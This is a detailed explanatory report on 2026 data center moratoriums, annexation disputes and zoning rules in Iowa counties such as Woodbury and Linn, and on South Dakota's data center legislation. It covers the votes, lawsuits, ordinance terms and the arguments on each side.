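Opponents gathered in the Salix city park on June 15, with crowd estimates ranging from more than 100 to more than 150. State Senator Kevin Alons, a Republican from Salix, and former congressman Steve King attended, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Community members gather in Salix to protest data centers* (2026). King, also a Republican and a longtime opponent of a carbon dioxide pipeline planned for the region, argued that developers should pay the whole cost of their projects without subsidies.

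Union leaders set up in another part of the park to argue for data centers. Chad Small, a representative of International Union of Operating Engineers Local 234 who grew up in the area, promised jobs with benefits and pensions. He told Iowa Public Radio that Salix once had two auto body shops and two bars but now did not have even a gas station. He said the town's biggest landowner was the Catholic Church, which paid no taxes.

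Many of the complaints were about how Salix had annexed the land. Neighbors told the county supervisors on June 16 that nobody had notified them. Mark Nelson, who chairs the board, said the annexation had blindsided the county too. Steve Corey, who lives near the site and helped organize the rally, brought the supervisors a petition and argued that annexation had let developers avoid the kind of county oversight that wind and solar projects had faced.

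### Why the county's vote could not stop the project

*Data centers’ new tool* (Skibell and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that cities in most states, including Iowa, can annex land without the county's approval. Once Salix annexed the farmland, only the city could rezone it, but the county supervisors could still control what happened on the unincorporated land around it.

Before the June 23 vote, Janet Yanak, whose property borders the Salix site, urged the supervisors to act so that a second project could not arrive before they had written strong rules. Geoff Greenwood, a MidAmerican spokesperson, pointed out that the site was within city limits and that the county's moratorium would not affect it. He added that the company had helped bring 36 data center projects to its service area since 2007.

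Several residents spoke for the moratorium at the June 23 meeting. Corey argued that data centers belonged in industrial areas and that people who would live across the road from one could not recover from it. Dean Bradham of Plumbers and Steamfitters Local 33 objected that Woodbury was too quick to block anything good. "We can either be on the train or we can be left behind," he said, according to Iowa Public Radio.

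Senator Alons told the supervisors that MidAmerican had evaded questions about the project's size and scope. Ung called that account "chilling" and asked the public to see the moratorium as "an olive branch". The board then adopted it 5–0.

The vote gave the supervisors time to write rules, but it did not stop other cities from annexing land for data centers. In February, two weeks after Linn County, Iowa, adopted rules on water use and economic incentives, Google ended negotiations with the county and said it would ask the city of Palo to annex its site. The Salix annexation came before Woodbury County had a moratorium or any data center rules, so it could not have been a way to avoid either. But if Woodbury now adopts strict rules, developers will have more reason to seek annexation by a city.

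### Plymouth, Sioux and Emmet counties

Plymouth and Sioux counties, north of Woodbury, adopted one-year moratoriums a week before Woodbury did. Plymouth's supervisors voted 4–0 on June 16. Hayworth cited minutes of the Sioux County supervisors that give the same date for their moratorium. His headline described the two counties as "joining Woodbury", although Woodbury's supervisors had only voiced support for a moratorium by then.

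Ung acknowledged that the moratoriums did not apply inside cities, but said "all three counties are passing moratoriums in response to what one city did." All three boards voted within two weeks of MidAmerican's confirmation, which supports his explanation.

Sioux County Supervisor Craig Hoftyzer gave broader reasons for the moratorium in an interview for Sioux County Radio's *Sioux County Places One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers, Battery Storage Projects*. He said many people were asking how data centers would affect property values and the environment, and the county wanted time to write ordinances like those it already had for wind and solar farms. He doubted that data centers created many jobs or that their property taxes would justify the resources they used, but said the county might still accept them. A county could have raised these concerns without the Salix site, though the site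 may have made them urgent.

The Sioux County moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems, large banks of batteries that store power for the grid. In late August, residents of Hull, a city in Sioux County, questioned the company PathOne about power supplies, local benefits and whether they could trust it. The city had wanted to know more about possible data center development in the area. The county's moratorium would not stop a project inside Hull's city limits.

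Supervisors in Emmet County, farther east on the Minnesota border, voted unanimously in August to adopt a one-year moratorium, according to KIWA Radio's *Emmet County Passes One‑Year Moratorium on Data Centers*. Board chair Lisa Hansen said no company had contacted the county, but residents were asking what a data center would mean in a drought or a power shortage. County officials planned to finish writing rules for solar panels before starting on data centers, which could leave them much less than a year to write the data center rules.

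### Salix considers its own moratorium

Because only the city could pause development on the annexed land, opponents took their case to the Salix council. More than 120 people packed city hall on July 8 for a meeting that lasted over two and a half hours. Opponents submitted a petition with 70 signatures, according to Siouxland Public Media's *More than 100 people in Salix, Iowa debate merits of data center* (2026).

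Construction workers at the meeting described data centers in Council Bluffs and the Des Moines area as an economic boon. Leo Jochum said many of Salix's businesses had closed over the past 60 years and that a data center would help the remaining ones and lower taxes. Opponents feared for the town's quiet rural life. Tony Wortmann came from Stanton, Nebraska, and described living near a large cryptocurrency mine. "Our houses rattled," he said. A cryptocurrency mine is also full of computers, but how loud a data center in Salix would be depends on its cooling equipment and its distance from houses.

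Coly Brown, an official of the Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska, told the council that the tribe opposed a data center and wanted a formal consultation between the two governments. Brown said the tribe's territory was four miles from Salix and that a large development could harm an important aquifer.

MidAmerican's Adam Jablonski said at the same meeting, "There is no customer, there is no development plan." The council voted 3–2 for the concept of a one-year moratorium. Mayor Nelson said the members would have to vote again in August to put it into effect.

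On August 3, MidAmerican Energy (2026) wrote to the council to introduce Google as the project's customer. The same day, Perez (2026) reported in *Google finalizes agreement with MidAmerican Energy for possible data center in Salix* that a Google spokesperson had announced a completed agreement between the two companies. MidAmerican told the council, however, that its letter was not a project announcement, a development agreement or a request for approval. Both accounts can be right if the agreement was only between the companies. Google had probably committed to exploring the site, but it had not yet promised to build there.

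The council planned its second vote for August 12 but postponed the meeting after city officials received death threats on social media. Members voted on August 20, in front of more than 100 people, and rejected the moratorium 3–2. At least one member had changed sides since July. Gene Monk, who had proposed the moratorium, said just before the vote that he thought the council had already approved it and only had to settle the terms.

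Monk wanted a year for research, followed by a public vote. "It's too big of a decision for us five people," he said (Hayworth, 2026, *Salix Iowa Council shifts stance, does not place moratorium*). Council member Denise Burkhart first wanted to hear what Google would offer. "It may not be right for us," she said, but the council would not know until it asked.

Most members of the public who spoke that night supported the moratorium, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium* (2026). Mary Herbst of the Salix Guardian Alliance, which opposes the project, asked the council to give both city and rural residents a say. Winnebago tribal council member Keely Bassette Purscell said the tribe expected the project to affect it too and would fight it. The tribe had recently passed a resolution against hyperscale data centers on or near its reservation.

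Dolf Ivener, a Sioux City business owner and farmer, called the project a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to expand the tax base. Google's representative, Trent Fellers, asked the council to let the conversation continue. He said the company was still early in its planning and had not settled how much water and energy the center would use.

### What Salix still has to decide

Even with a moratorium rejected, the annexed land is still zoned for agriculture, and the council would have to rezone it before anyone could build a data center there. As of August 3, nobody had requested rezoning. MidAmerican promised not to pursue rezoning until residents had a specific development plan to review. It also said the Iowa Utilities Commission would have to approve any arrangement to supply the electricity.

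The rezoning vote will matter more than the moratorium vote did. The failed proposal would have let the council shorten the pause at any time, so a majority that favored the project could have lifted it early. Even with no moratorium, the council can refuse to rezone the land if a majority opposes the project. Opponents did lose a guaranteed period in which the city could write rules before Google applied.

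Salix can still write data center rules. Under the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling in the Worth County wind case, rules the council adopted before approving Google's plans would generally apply to the company, even if Google had already spent heavily on the site. But a town of 295 may have few staff to draft them, and Google could submit its plan first. No rezoning request or formal proposal seems to have become public since August.

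### The county's lawsuit over the annexation

Salix residents had petitioned County Attorney James Loomis to look into the annexation. On July 14, after a private briefing from his office, all five supervisors agreed to seek a court review. "We will let a judge decide," Chairman Nelson said (Hayworth, 2026, *Woodbury County officials seeking court review on annexation process in Salix, Iowa*).

The county filed its petition in the Iowa District Court on August 4. It mainly alleges that Salix accepted applications for land that did not adjoin the city. State law requires a common boundary of at least 50 feet, and four of the five applicants did not meet that requirement, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Woodbury County files petition against City of Salix for land annexation* (2026).

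The county also alleges that Salix left it too little time before the vote to discuss the plan, propose changes or pass its own resolution. It says the city did not provide a correct boundary map or correct legal descriptions of the county roads involved. Iowa Public Radio also reported an allegation that the city failed to notify residents properly.

Mayor Nelson had defended the annexation on July 16. He said the law firm Crary Huff had advised the city throughout, checked the statutes and looked at court cases about similar cities. "We followed state law every single step of the way," he said (Hayworth, 2026, *With possible Woodbury County lawsuit looming, Salix mayor defends annexation process*). He spoke almost three weeks before the county filed, so his defense does not answer each allegation.

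The boundary allegation may depend on whether the court measures the five properties separately or together. If each property must touch the old city limits, four of the five do not, by the county's account. Salix could argue that the properties formed a single block, which met the 50-foot requirement. The allegations about consultation, notice and maps depend more on what the city sent and when. If a judge found a mistake there, the judge might still have to decide whether it was serious enough to undo the annexation.

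If the court voided the whole annexation, the land would return to county zoning. The Woodbury moratorium would then cover it until June 23, 2027, and the supervisors would take over the rezoning decision, which is now the city's. But Salix could presumably correct its mistakes and try again. If the court voided the annexation of only the four properties that allegedly did not adjoin the city, Salix might keep the fifth and try to annex the others one at a time from there.

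The Salix council met in closed session with its lawyers for 45 minutes on August 6, according to Siouxland Public Media's *Data center moratorium?* (2026). The case was still pending on August 21, and no hearing date or ruling appears to have become public since.

### Writing rules for unincorporated Woodbury County

While the lawsuit continued, the county's zoning commission began work on rules for the land the county still controlled. On July 27, it scheduled three listening sessions: in Sloan on August 31, in Moville on September 21 and in Salix on November 9. It could add more, possibly in the eastern part of the county. Woodbury County (2026) asked for views on what to require of data centers, which zoning districts should allow them and whether each should need a conditional use permit. One option was to restrict them to the General Industrial district.

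The sessions covered only unincorporated land, so they were likely to disappoint people who came to talk about Google. At the July meeting, Supervisor Kent Carper warned about feelings in the Salix area and asked for clear messages about this limit. *First Woodbury County town hall meeting concerning data centers takes place Monday* (Hayworth, 2026) reports that security was due to attend the first session because of strong emotions about the subject.

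Carper also asked the commissioners about conflicts of interest. Commissioner Steve Corey, the rally organizer, told his colleagues that his acreage was about two miles from a potential data center area and that he would take part but remain neutral (Woodbury County Zoning Commission, 2026). His public opposition in June makes that promise harder to rely on, and a developer unhappy with the final rules might cite it. Still, the commission only makes recommendations, and Corey was one of five members voting that day.

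In a preliminary report to the commission dated August 26, planning staff suggested starting from the county's existing standards for conditional use permits. Those standards require a project to suit its surroundings, have adequate public services and not cause "substantial or undue" harm to neighboring property, traffic or utilities. They give officials a lot of discretion but set no noise limit in decibels or minimum distance from a house.

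The permit standards also apply only to uses that the zoning district allows, so the commission would have to recommend adding data centers to the county's land use table. The staff outline for an ordinance covers definitions, setbacks, environmental standards and financial guarantees for removing an abandoned center. More than 40 pages of sample ordinances from Iowa, some still in draft, show how other places have handled these subjects.

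Written comments on the subject of the preliminary report were mostly about water and electricity. Many commenters also feared noise and the loss of farmland, distrusted developers' assurances, and wanted strict permits with continued monitoring. The commenters chose to write in, so their comments do not measure opinion across the county.

The county's comprehensive plan reflects more varied priorities. In the survey for the plan, 87 percent of respondents agreed that preserving farmland should be a priority. But when residents chose the most important topics for the next 20 years, economic development drew the most responses, with 72, and 165 responses named a lack of jobs outside the cities as a weakness. These results could support arguments for or against a data center, though the plan is clearer about where industry should go.

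It directs industrial growth toward Sioux City and places with existing infrastructure, and discourages scattered development in farming areas. It highlights two certified industrial sites south of Sergeant Bluff, each about 117 acres. The Salix site is nearly eight times as large as either. If the county allowed data centers only on sites like those, smaller ones could fit, but a 900-acre campus would require the supervisors to rezone more land.

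Hayworth reported that the commission would advise the supervisors in 2027 on what to do when the moratorium ends. The Salix session was scheduled for November 9, about seven and a half months before the moratorium's end. In that time, the commission has to turn the comments into a draft, and the supervisors have to act on it. The county does not appear to have published a draft yet.

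## Moratoriums in other parts of Iowa

Woodbury County's supervisors wanted time to write data center rules, but Linn County, in eastern Iowa, already had them when its supervisors voted 2–1 on July 1, 2026, to stop taking applications under them for 18 months. The Inside Climate News article *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning* had described Linn County's rules as possibly among the most comprehensive local data center rules in the nation. The supervisor who voted no argued that a pause would send developers to small cities with weaker protections.

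### Linn County's rules for large data centers

Google and QTS are building data centers in Cedar Rapids, Linn County's largest city, under city rules. Unincorporated Linn County had no data centers in early 2026, but Google was considering a site near the small city of Palo, close to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, which Google is helping to restart.

County staff concluded that the existing zoning code did not suit such a project. They hired three consultants and sought advice from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has long experience with large data center campuses. On February 18, the supervisors unanimously created a zoning district for large data centers, Exclusive Use-Three (EU-3). The planning commission had endorsed a version covering any center designed for more than 20 MW or using more than 50 gallons of water a minute for cooling, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn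 County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors*.

A developer has to persuade the supervisors to rezone land to EU-3 before building a large center, and they can refuse. The staff draft, Linn County's *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026), also required the developer to:

- submit a study showing that the project would have enough water without undue harm to other users;
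- sign a water-use agreement with the county before getting a building permit;
- sign an economic development agreement that includes a fund for community benefits;
- keep buildings 1,000 feet from residential zones and places of public assembly, unless the supervisors reduced the distance;
- hold average noise to 55 decibels at homes in adjacent residential zones, and test it every five years.

Linn County's final ordinance added requirements for waste and lighting plans. Planning director Charlie Nichols was confident that no data center ordinance in Iowa required more. The Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval* reported that he also thought it "entirely possible" that a developer would choose a place with fewer requirements.

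Google made that choice eight days later. On February 26, county staff told the company that the supervisors were willing to accept its economic terms. The same day, Google told the county it would ask Palo to annex the site instead, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Palo approves final reading of data center ordinance*. Google also dropped an agreement to pay for a $500,000 water study. Homegrown Iowan's *Google backs out of water study for proposed Linn County data center* (2026) put the site at 545 acres and the project's cost at more than $1 billion.

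### What the July vote paused

Linn County's moratorium stops new applications to rezone unincorporated land to EU-3. It runs through January 1, 2028, and the supervisors can shorten or extend it, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026) described it as a ban on all data centers. That description is probably too broad, because the January draft treated small centers as an industrial use that needed no EU-3 rezoning.

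The first version of the resolution would have let the county keep considering large data centers that shared a grid connection with a nuclear plant or a utility-scale solar farm, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County to consider temporary data center moratorium* (2026). Supervisor Brandy Meisheid, who proposed the moratorium, defended this exception because she believed Duane Arnold could not restart without data center money. Nichols advised removing it, telling the board that a moratorium had to apply to the whole EU-3 district to hold up legally. The supervisors unanimously struck the exception.

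The final wording still allows data centers beside zero-carbon plants, but only if the supervisors separately amend the zoning ordinance. On July 20, Nichols took the planning commission a proposal to allow data centers as accessories to nuclear plants in EU-2, an existing district for power plants. He conceded that the idea was hard to separate from Google's project, since Duane Arnold is the state's only nuclear plant, Iowa Public Radio reported. EU-2 also covers gas-fired plants, so the amendment would need careful wording to exclude data centers built beside those. Nichols expected to have draft language no earlier than August 17, and no decision appears to have become public.

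### The arguments on each side

The supervisors voted after nearly three hours of comment and debate. Meisheid had supported both the February ordinance and Google's original plan, but she said the number of projects had since changed her mind. By her count, developers had tied up about 3,500 acres in the county, including land inside cities. She listed up to 12 buildings in Cedar Rapids, six near Palo and possible sites on Highway 30 and near Walford. "We cannot move forward without knowing what our community can sustain," she said. She chose 18 months because the engineering firm Stantec had estimated that a thorough regional water report would take about 17.

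Board chair Kirsten Running-Marquardt based much of her case on electricity. She said the utility Alliant Energy had told her it planned to supply the Cedar Rapids data centers from a proposed 720 MW gas plant in rural Linn County, and that ratepayers would share the infrastructure costs. She had repeatedly asked, without success, for a transmission company to move its lines away from school property and ballfields. She recalled an investor telling her that pollution from the gas plants would be a "shared sacrifice."

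Sami Scheetz voted no. He called residents' worries "completely legitimate" but pointed out that the county had spent about eight months on an ordinance that already required a water study and let the supervisors reject any project. No developer had applied under it. "We would be suspending an ordinance before we have ever tested it," he said. Because cities set their own rules, he expected the pause to push projects to wherever the rules were weakest. He also objected that the resolution had gone on the agenda with only 24 hours' notice. His motion to send the resolution to the planning commission for a hearing failed, and nobody seconded his proposal to cut the pause to nine months.

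Union representatives warned about lost construction jobs, and one asked whether the supervisors had been serious in February. But Jon Lee, who lives near the proposed gas plant, argued that a study of one project's water use could not show what would happen if 10 or 20 centers drew on the same wells and rivers.

Lee's point is the best reason to pause even with good rules in place, because the ordinance applies to projects one at a time. The supervisors could have refused each application until they had the regional data, as Scheetz implied, but they would have had to defend every refusal. The weakness in Meisheid's case is that the moratorium doesn't stop most of the buildings she listed, which were in Cedar Rapids or on land that Google wanted Palo to annex.

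### Testing the displacement argument at Palo

On July 1, Scheetz spoke of places with "fewer protections." Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026) presented his argument as one about staff, since a small town has fewer people to negotiate with a company like Google. Palo, which has about 1,400 residents, is an obvious test of that argument. Iowa Public Radio's *Google’s data center plans in Palo stir up support from the mayor* (2026) reported that Mayor Bryan Busch told residents in March that he wanted the city to be a good partner to Google.

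The timing does not support blaming the moratorium. Google turned to Palo four months before it began, and the city says it first heard of a possible annexation in the last week of January, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Divided Palo council approves second reading of data center ordinance*. The county's strict rules were still a draft then. If county policy drove Google away, it was probably the ordinance Scheetz was defending.

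Google gave a different reason, telling the county that annexation "best prioritizes our long-term investment and the region's economic benefits." Inside Climate News' *Google's Response to an Iowa County's New Data Center Requirements?* treated the move as an attempt to avoid the county's water and economic agreements. The timing fits that reading, but the county was willing to accept Google's economic terms, which suggests that money was not the only issue. A developer can leave a county's jurisdiction without any moratorium, as the Salix annexation also showed. No other developer is known to have moved a project from unincorporated Linn County into a city since July.

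The worry about weaker protections has more support. Palo had no data center ordinance when Google approached it. On July 20, the council voted 4–1 to adopt one with standards for setbacks, noise and traffic. The ordinance defers to the Iowa Department of Natural Resources and other authorities on water use, whereas Linn County wanted its own water agreement with the developer. Resident Shelly Jacobus asked for a six-month moratorium and fewer loopholes. Another resident complained that the council had changed nothing between readings.

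Council member Eric Van Kerckhove saw the ordinance as increasing local control. Under county zoning, he said, Palo would have been a stakeholder but "not the final decision maker." Other members expected to settle residents' concerns in a development agreement, which the city would negotiate only after Google applied. Palo could still get strong terms, but Google would already have chosen its site when negotiations began.

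Google described its plans at a public meeting on October 22. It wants to start construction on six buildings early in 2027 and finish by 2031. It expects to use 10 to 14 million gallons of water a day, more than a hundred times the cooling threshold in the county's definition of a large center. Google promised to pay for all the water and wastewater infrastructure, according to KCRR's *Google Answers Residents' Questions About Proposed Palo Data Center* (2026). The project still needed the city council's approval.

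A week later, Billingham (2026) reported in *Google gives Palo details and water study on data center* that Google was also agreeing to pay for a regional water study led by Linn County. The county would thus regain some of what it lost in February. But the study alone would not give it any control over how much water the center uses, whereas the water-use agreement might have.

### The supervisor election

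In November, Scheetz, a Democrat, faced Republican Rex Meyer, who supported the moratorium. Voters were also choosing between parties in a year of large Democratic gains, so Direct Message News was too confident in calling the race the first clean electoral test of the issue.

*2026 Iowa General Election Results* (Hense, 2026) listed the race as undecided on election night. The moratorium kept its majority either way, because Running-Marquardt won another term, though without a Republican opponent, and Meisheid's seat was not on the ballot. The board would become unanimous if Meyer won and remain split 2–1 if Scheetz did.

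### Dubuque County

Supervisors in Dubuque County, on the Mississippi River, also split 2–1 in approving a one-year moratorium. The county's planning and zoning commission had scheduled a discussion for May 19 about possible future interest from technology companies. No company had applied for a data center, but hundreds of people attended in person or online. A petition on the campaign site MoveOn.org against data centers in the area gathered more than 7,800 signatures, according to KHAK's *Dubuque County Supervisors Approve One-Year Moratorium on Data Center*. People can sign such petitions from anywhere, so the total may include people who live outside the county.

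In late May, the supervisors adopted a 12-month moratorium, instead of the four-month one in a draft, to give the county time to write an ordinance. The Corridor Business Journal dated the vote May 23, a Saturday, so the exact day is doubtful. Ann McDonough and Harley Pothoff voted yes. Wayne Kenniker voted no, telling residents that "this simple moratorium is not protection for you or for the county." He feared that it could put the county "in the wrong spot." Unlike Scheetz, he did not argue that developers would go elsewhere.

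The city of Peosta, in Dubuque County, adopted its own six-month moratorium on June 23 while it developed rules. A city moratorium closes the gap that worried Scheetz while it is in effect.

### Adams, Iowa and Marshall counties

The supervisors in these three counties voted without dissent, and none of them named a project. Adams County, in the southwest, adopted its two-year moratorium on June 15. The Adams County Board of Supervisors said in its hearing notice that staff needed to study electricity and water demand, noise and visual effects before drafting changes to the land use code. The county knew of no data centers within its borders but reported or expected growing interest from developers. Residents at the hearing suggested a study committee and asked for public notice if a company showed interest, according to the board.

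Iowa County, west of Johnson County, followed on July 31 with a one-year pause. Its Board of Supervisors cited the lack of specific data center rules and feared that approvals during its review could leave the county with incompatible land uses.

Marshall County's zoning commission, in central Iowa, recommended a six-month moratorium in late August to allow time to do research and propose regulations, according to the Times Republican's *Marshall County Zoning Commission unanimously recommends six-month data center moratorium* (2026). The recommendation came while a dispute over data centers continued at the city level. Officials removed the term "large scale" from the draft, so the pause would apply to data centers of any size (Times Republican, 2026).

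The supervisors adopted the six-month moratorium 3–0 on September 23, according to the Times Republican's *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution* (2026). It should end in late March 2027 unless they extend it. All three supervisors, who are Republicans, won re-election in November despite Democratic gains across much of Iowa, according to the Times Republican's *Election 2026* (2026). It is unclear how much the moratorium vote mattered to voters.

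### The counties that acted earlier

Several Iowa counties had acted before the June votes. The table's entries for five of them come from *Iowa Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory that runs to April.

| County | Date of vote | Main reason | Project in view | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | June 23, 2025 | No data center rules; safety, property rights and roads | None named in the moratorium | Not known |
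| Johnson | November 6, 2025 | Possible strain on power and water; need to amend the development code | None named | November 8, 2026, unless extended |
| Shelby | March 17, 2026 | No rules for data centers or digital asset mining | None named | July 1, 2027 |
| Adair | March 18, 2026 | A planned transmission line, land negotiations, and demand for power and water | Applied Digital's interest in a 200 MW center | Not known |
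| Union | March 18, 2026, to prepare a moratorium | Concern about utilities; wish for a research committee | A data center owned by a rural electric cooperative | Up to one year; formal resolution pending in April |

The first three dates are the best supported, because the inventory links each to a numbered county resolution. The Gazette, a Cedar Rapids newspaper, also dated Clarke County's vote to June 2025. *Temporary moratorium on new data centers in eastern Iowa county* (Hanson, 2025) reported Johnson County's unanimous vote the day after it took place. The Adair and Union dates come from local news reports. Union County's research committee included a representative of the cooperative that owned the data center under discussion.

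On June 17, KLEM incorrectly listed Linn County among those with an active moratorium. Linn's supervisors didn't vote until two weeks later, and the resolution was still a proposal on June 30. KLEM gave no source for its list. It may have mistaken the February ordinance for a moratorium, but there is no direct evidence of how the error arose.

Older moratoriums in Iowa have had mixed results. Jones County adopted one in October 2024 and replaced it in 2025 with permanent rules that require a special use permit. Story County's pause was due to end in March 2026. By then, the supervisors had taken the data center section out of their draft ordinance and asked staff to pursue another extension. *Iowa Moratoria* could not confirm that extension. Clayton and Mitchell counties had pauses due to end on December 31, 2026.

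### Whether the Legislature has acted

The Iowa Legislature does not appear to have passed a law in 2026 expanding or limiting county powers over data centers, and no specific proposal to do so has come up in these disputes. In *Here's what Iowans can — and can't — do about hyperscale data centers*, Billingham (2026) wrote that local governments have limited power and asked whether they should make such large decisions at all.

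Meisheid wants to use Linn County's moratorium partly to seek a state law that would stop utilities from passing data centers' power costs on to ordinary customers. Such a law would address one of the complaints about the Cedar Rapids projects, but developers could still ask cities to annex their sites. Preventing that would require a change to Iowa's annexation law.

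## What the South Dakota Legislature decided

South Dakota has a law much like the one Supervisor Meisheid wants for Iowa. Since July 1, 2026, Senate Bill 135 has required electricity providers to recover the costs of serving large data centers from those data centers. It also bars the state from overriding local data center rules. The Legislature passed the bill after rejecting two statewide moratoriums. It also rejected the tax incentives that developers wanted. Applied Digital then shelved a planned $5 billion campus in Deuel County, in the far east of the state.

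South Dakota had no hyperscale data centers at the time. Its largest data center was a 30 MW cryptocurrency mine in Sully County, according to the Legislative Research Council's memorandum *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

### The two rejected moratoriums

Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican from Rapid City, and Representative Erin Healy of Sioux Falls, the Democratic leader in the House, each introduced a moratorium bill on February 4. Howard's SB 232 contained only a moratorium, while Healy's HB 1301 also included permanent rules on costs. The table draws on the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026), *Amendment 232A* (2026) and *House Bill 1301* (2026).

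| | SB 232 as introduced | SB 232 as amended | HB 1301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers covered | 50 MW or more | Any with two of four features: over 250,000 square feet; 50 MW or more; AI training or large-scale machine learning; shared premises with undisclosed users | 20 MW or more |
| End of the pause | June 30, 2027 | June 30, 2027 | June 30, 2027 |
| Exempt projects | None | Those with every final approval, permit and grid connection agreement before July 1, 2026 | None |
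| Permanent rules | None | None | Electricity costs, annual reports and decommissioning |

South Dakota laws usually take effect on July 1, so each pause would have lasted a year. Both bills would have stopped construction and expansion, while most county moratoriums in Nebraska and Iowa stop applications. Under the South Dakota bills, a developer could have spent the year getting land rezoned and permits approved, and been ready to build in July 2027.

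The amendment to SB 232 changed which projects the pause would cover. A 60 MW cryptocurrency mine in a small building with a known operator would have been exempt because it had only one of the four features, while a 30 MW center that trained AI models in a 300,000-square-foot building would have had to wait.

HB 1301 would have made every data center pay the full cost of its electric service and decommissioning. It would have kept other customers from having to pay for power lines or plants if a center closed early. Centers of 20 MW or more would also have had to propose ways to supply some or all of their own power, report on their demand and owners each year, and post a bond for decommissioning within a year of opening.

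Committees in both chambers voted on the bills on February 18. House State Affairs voted 10–2 to defer HB 1301 to the 41st legislative day, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1301* (2026). This kills a bill because the session never reaches that day. Senate State Affairs accepted Howard's amendment to SB 232, but a motion to recommend the bill failed 3–5, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 232* (2026). A motion to defer it then tied 4–4. The senators argued over whether they could vote again, then tabled the bill 5–3, KOTA Radio reported.

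Supporters wanted a pause so that counties and cities could deal with zoning and infrastructure first. Opponents, including local officials and industry representatives, said local governments should decide for themselves whether to have a moratorium. Howard felt the committee had sided with lobbyists over residents.

The opponents were right that a county could pause on its own, as Yankton County did five months later, but this requires a county board that wants a pause. Liz Tiger of Dakota Rural Action, a conservation group, told South Dakota News Watch (2026) that people were turning to the state because they had lost confidence in local government. She cited a January meeting where the Sioux Falls City Council voted one way on part of a data center rezoning, then voted again after residents had left.

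### SB 135, section by section

Two Republicans, Senate President Pro Tempore Chris Karr and House Speaker Jon Hansen, wrote the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 135*. It passed its first committee 5–4 on the day SB 232 failed, and Governor Larry Rhoden signed it on March 24. Its first section only names the act the "Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens".

Under Section 2, the law covers data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more. The threshold is probably a response to opponents who argued at the committee hearing that the definition could include hospitals and universities. It excludes some centers now planned. Thompson (2026) reported in *South Dakota passes ‘Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens’* that the developer Sequitor Edge is planning a 2 MW center in the Black Hills that could expand to 10 MW. The law would cover that center only if it expanded.

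Section 3 requires each electricity provider to write separate terms of service for data centers. Those terms must make the center reimburse all costs "fairly attributed" to it, including costs that remain if it closes or sharply cuts its use. For example, if a utility builds a substation for a center that shuts after six years, the data center company, rather than other customers, should pay the part of the substation's cost that the utility has not yet recovered.

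SB 135 does not define "fairly attributed." The cost of a substation for one customer is easy to assign, but the cost of a new power plant that serves a growing region is harder to divide. The law also does not freeze rates. A failed rival bill, SB 235, would have barred providers from raising residential rates to subsidize a data center, but the final SB 135 has no such clause.

HB 1038, which Rhoden signed the same day, lets the state Public Utilities Commission charge a data center of 10 MW or more for the cost of reviewing its electricity contract. The commission reviews such contracts only for certain utilities, and the Legislative Research Council notes that the commission does not regulate data centers themselves.

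Under Section 4, the state "may not preempt or otherwise limit" the authority of counties, cities and other political subdivisions to limit, prohibit or otherwise regulate data centers. The section names ordinances and resolutions, so it should cover a moratorium passed as either.

The protection applies only to rules for data centers of 10 MW or more, because of the definition in section 2. It also covers only local restrictions, so a county that wanted a data center could not use it against a future statewide moratorium. A later Legislature could also repeal the protection.

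Under Section 5, a data center's operator must tell each local water provider how much water the center expects to use before it starts operating. Each provider decides in writing whether the local supply can support that use, and the operator submits the decisions to the state Board of Water Management. If every provider finds the supply sufficient, the board must publicly state that the operator has met the requirement. The board can still limit how much water the center takes, after allowing for homes and essential public services.

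The section doesn't say what happens if a provider refuses. Section 6 refers to centers "authorized to operate" under the law, so the drafters probably meant a refusal to keep a center closed, but an operator could dispute that. The notice is also due only before operation, not before construction, so a company could finish the buildings before anyone rules on the water.

Section 6 requires operators to report their average water use to the board twice a year and requires the board to publish the figures. Nebraska's LB1010 requires a broader report but doesn't require the state to publish it.

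### What counties have to do for themselves

SB 135 sets no limits on noise and no minimum distance from homes, so a county that wants such rules has to write them. Howard's SB 127 would have limited nuisances from data centers, and proposals for noise limits and minimum distances both died in committee on February 18, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives* (2026).

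Local governments can use ordinary zoning tools, such as the conditional use permits that Rapid City's mayor proposed for hyperscale centers in April. SB 135 protects the authority to regulate, but that helps little in a county that has no rules for developers, and state law does not require counties to have zoning.

Counties and small cities also gained no say over projects just across a boundary. In January, Sioux Falls rezoned about 145 acres near the city of Brandon for a data center, and Brandon's residents had no official role. The House voted 41–21 against a bill that would have required a second permit from any city or county within a mile of a data center, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *South Dakota House rejects proposal*. Rural neighbors of Salix, Iowa, also complain that they have no say over projects across the boundary.

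South Dakota and Nebraska both leave siting decisions to local governments. Nebraska's LB663 sets deadlines for county permit decisions and narrows the grounds for refusal, and it is unclear whether a Nebraska county may ban data centers outright. South Dakota's law sets no deadline for counties and expressly protects their authority to prohibit large centers. It also addresses electricity costs and water more through statewide rules, which start at 10 MW, whereas the customer-pays clause in Nebraska's LB1261 applies only to very large customers with private power plants. A South Dakota county that had not yet written data center rules was therefore under less pressure from state law in July than a Nebraska county.

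### The tax incentives that failed

South Dakota taxes the servers and other equipment that data centers buy. Developers objected to that tax more than to anything in SB 135's final text, and legislators rejected several proposals to remove it.

Representative Kent Roe, a Republican whose district includes Deuel County, proposed a 50-year tax exemption for data centers in HB 1005. Steve DelBianco, president of the technology trade association NetChoice, told legislators that all of South Dakota's neighbors had enacted similar exemptions since his last visit six years earlier, according to SiouxFalls.Business' *Lawmakers kill bid to entice data centers to South Dakota*. Speaker Hansen opposed tax breaks for some of the world's largest companies. Rapid City Post's *Data center tax break proposal fails in South Dakota legislative committee* (2026) reported that the House committee rejected the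 bill 9–3.

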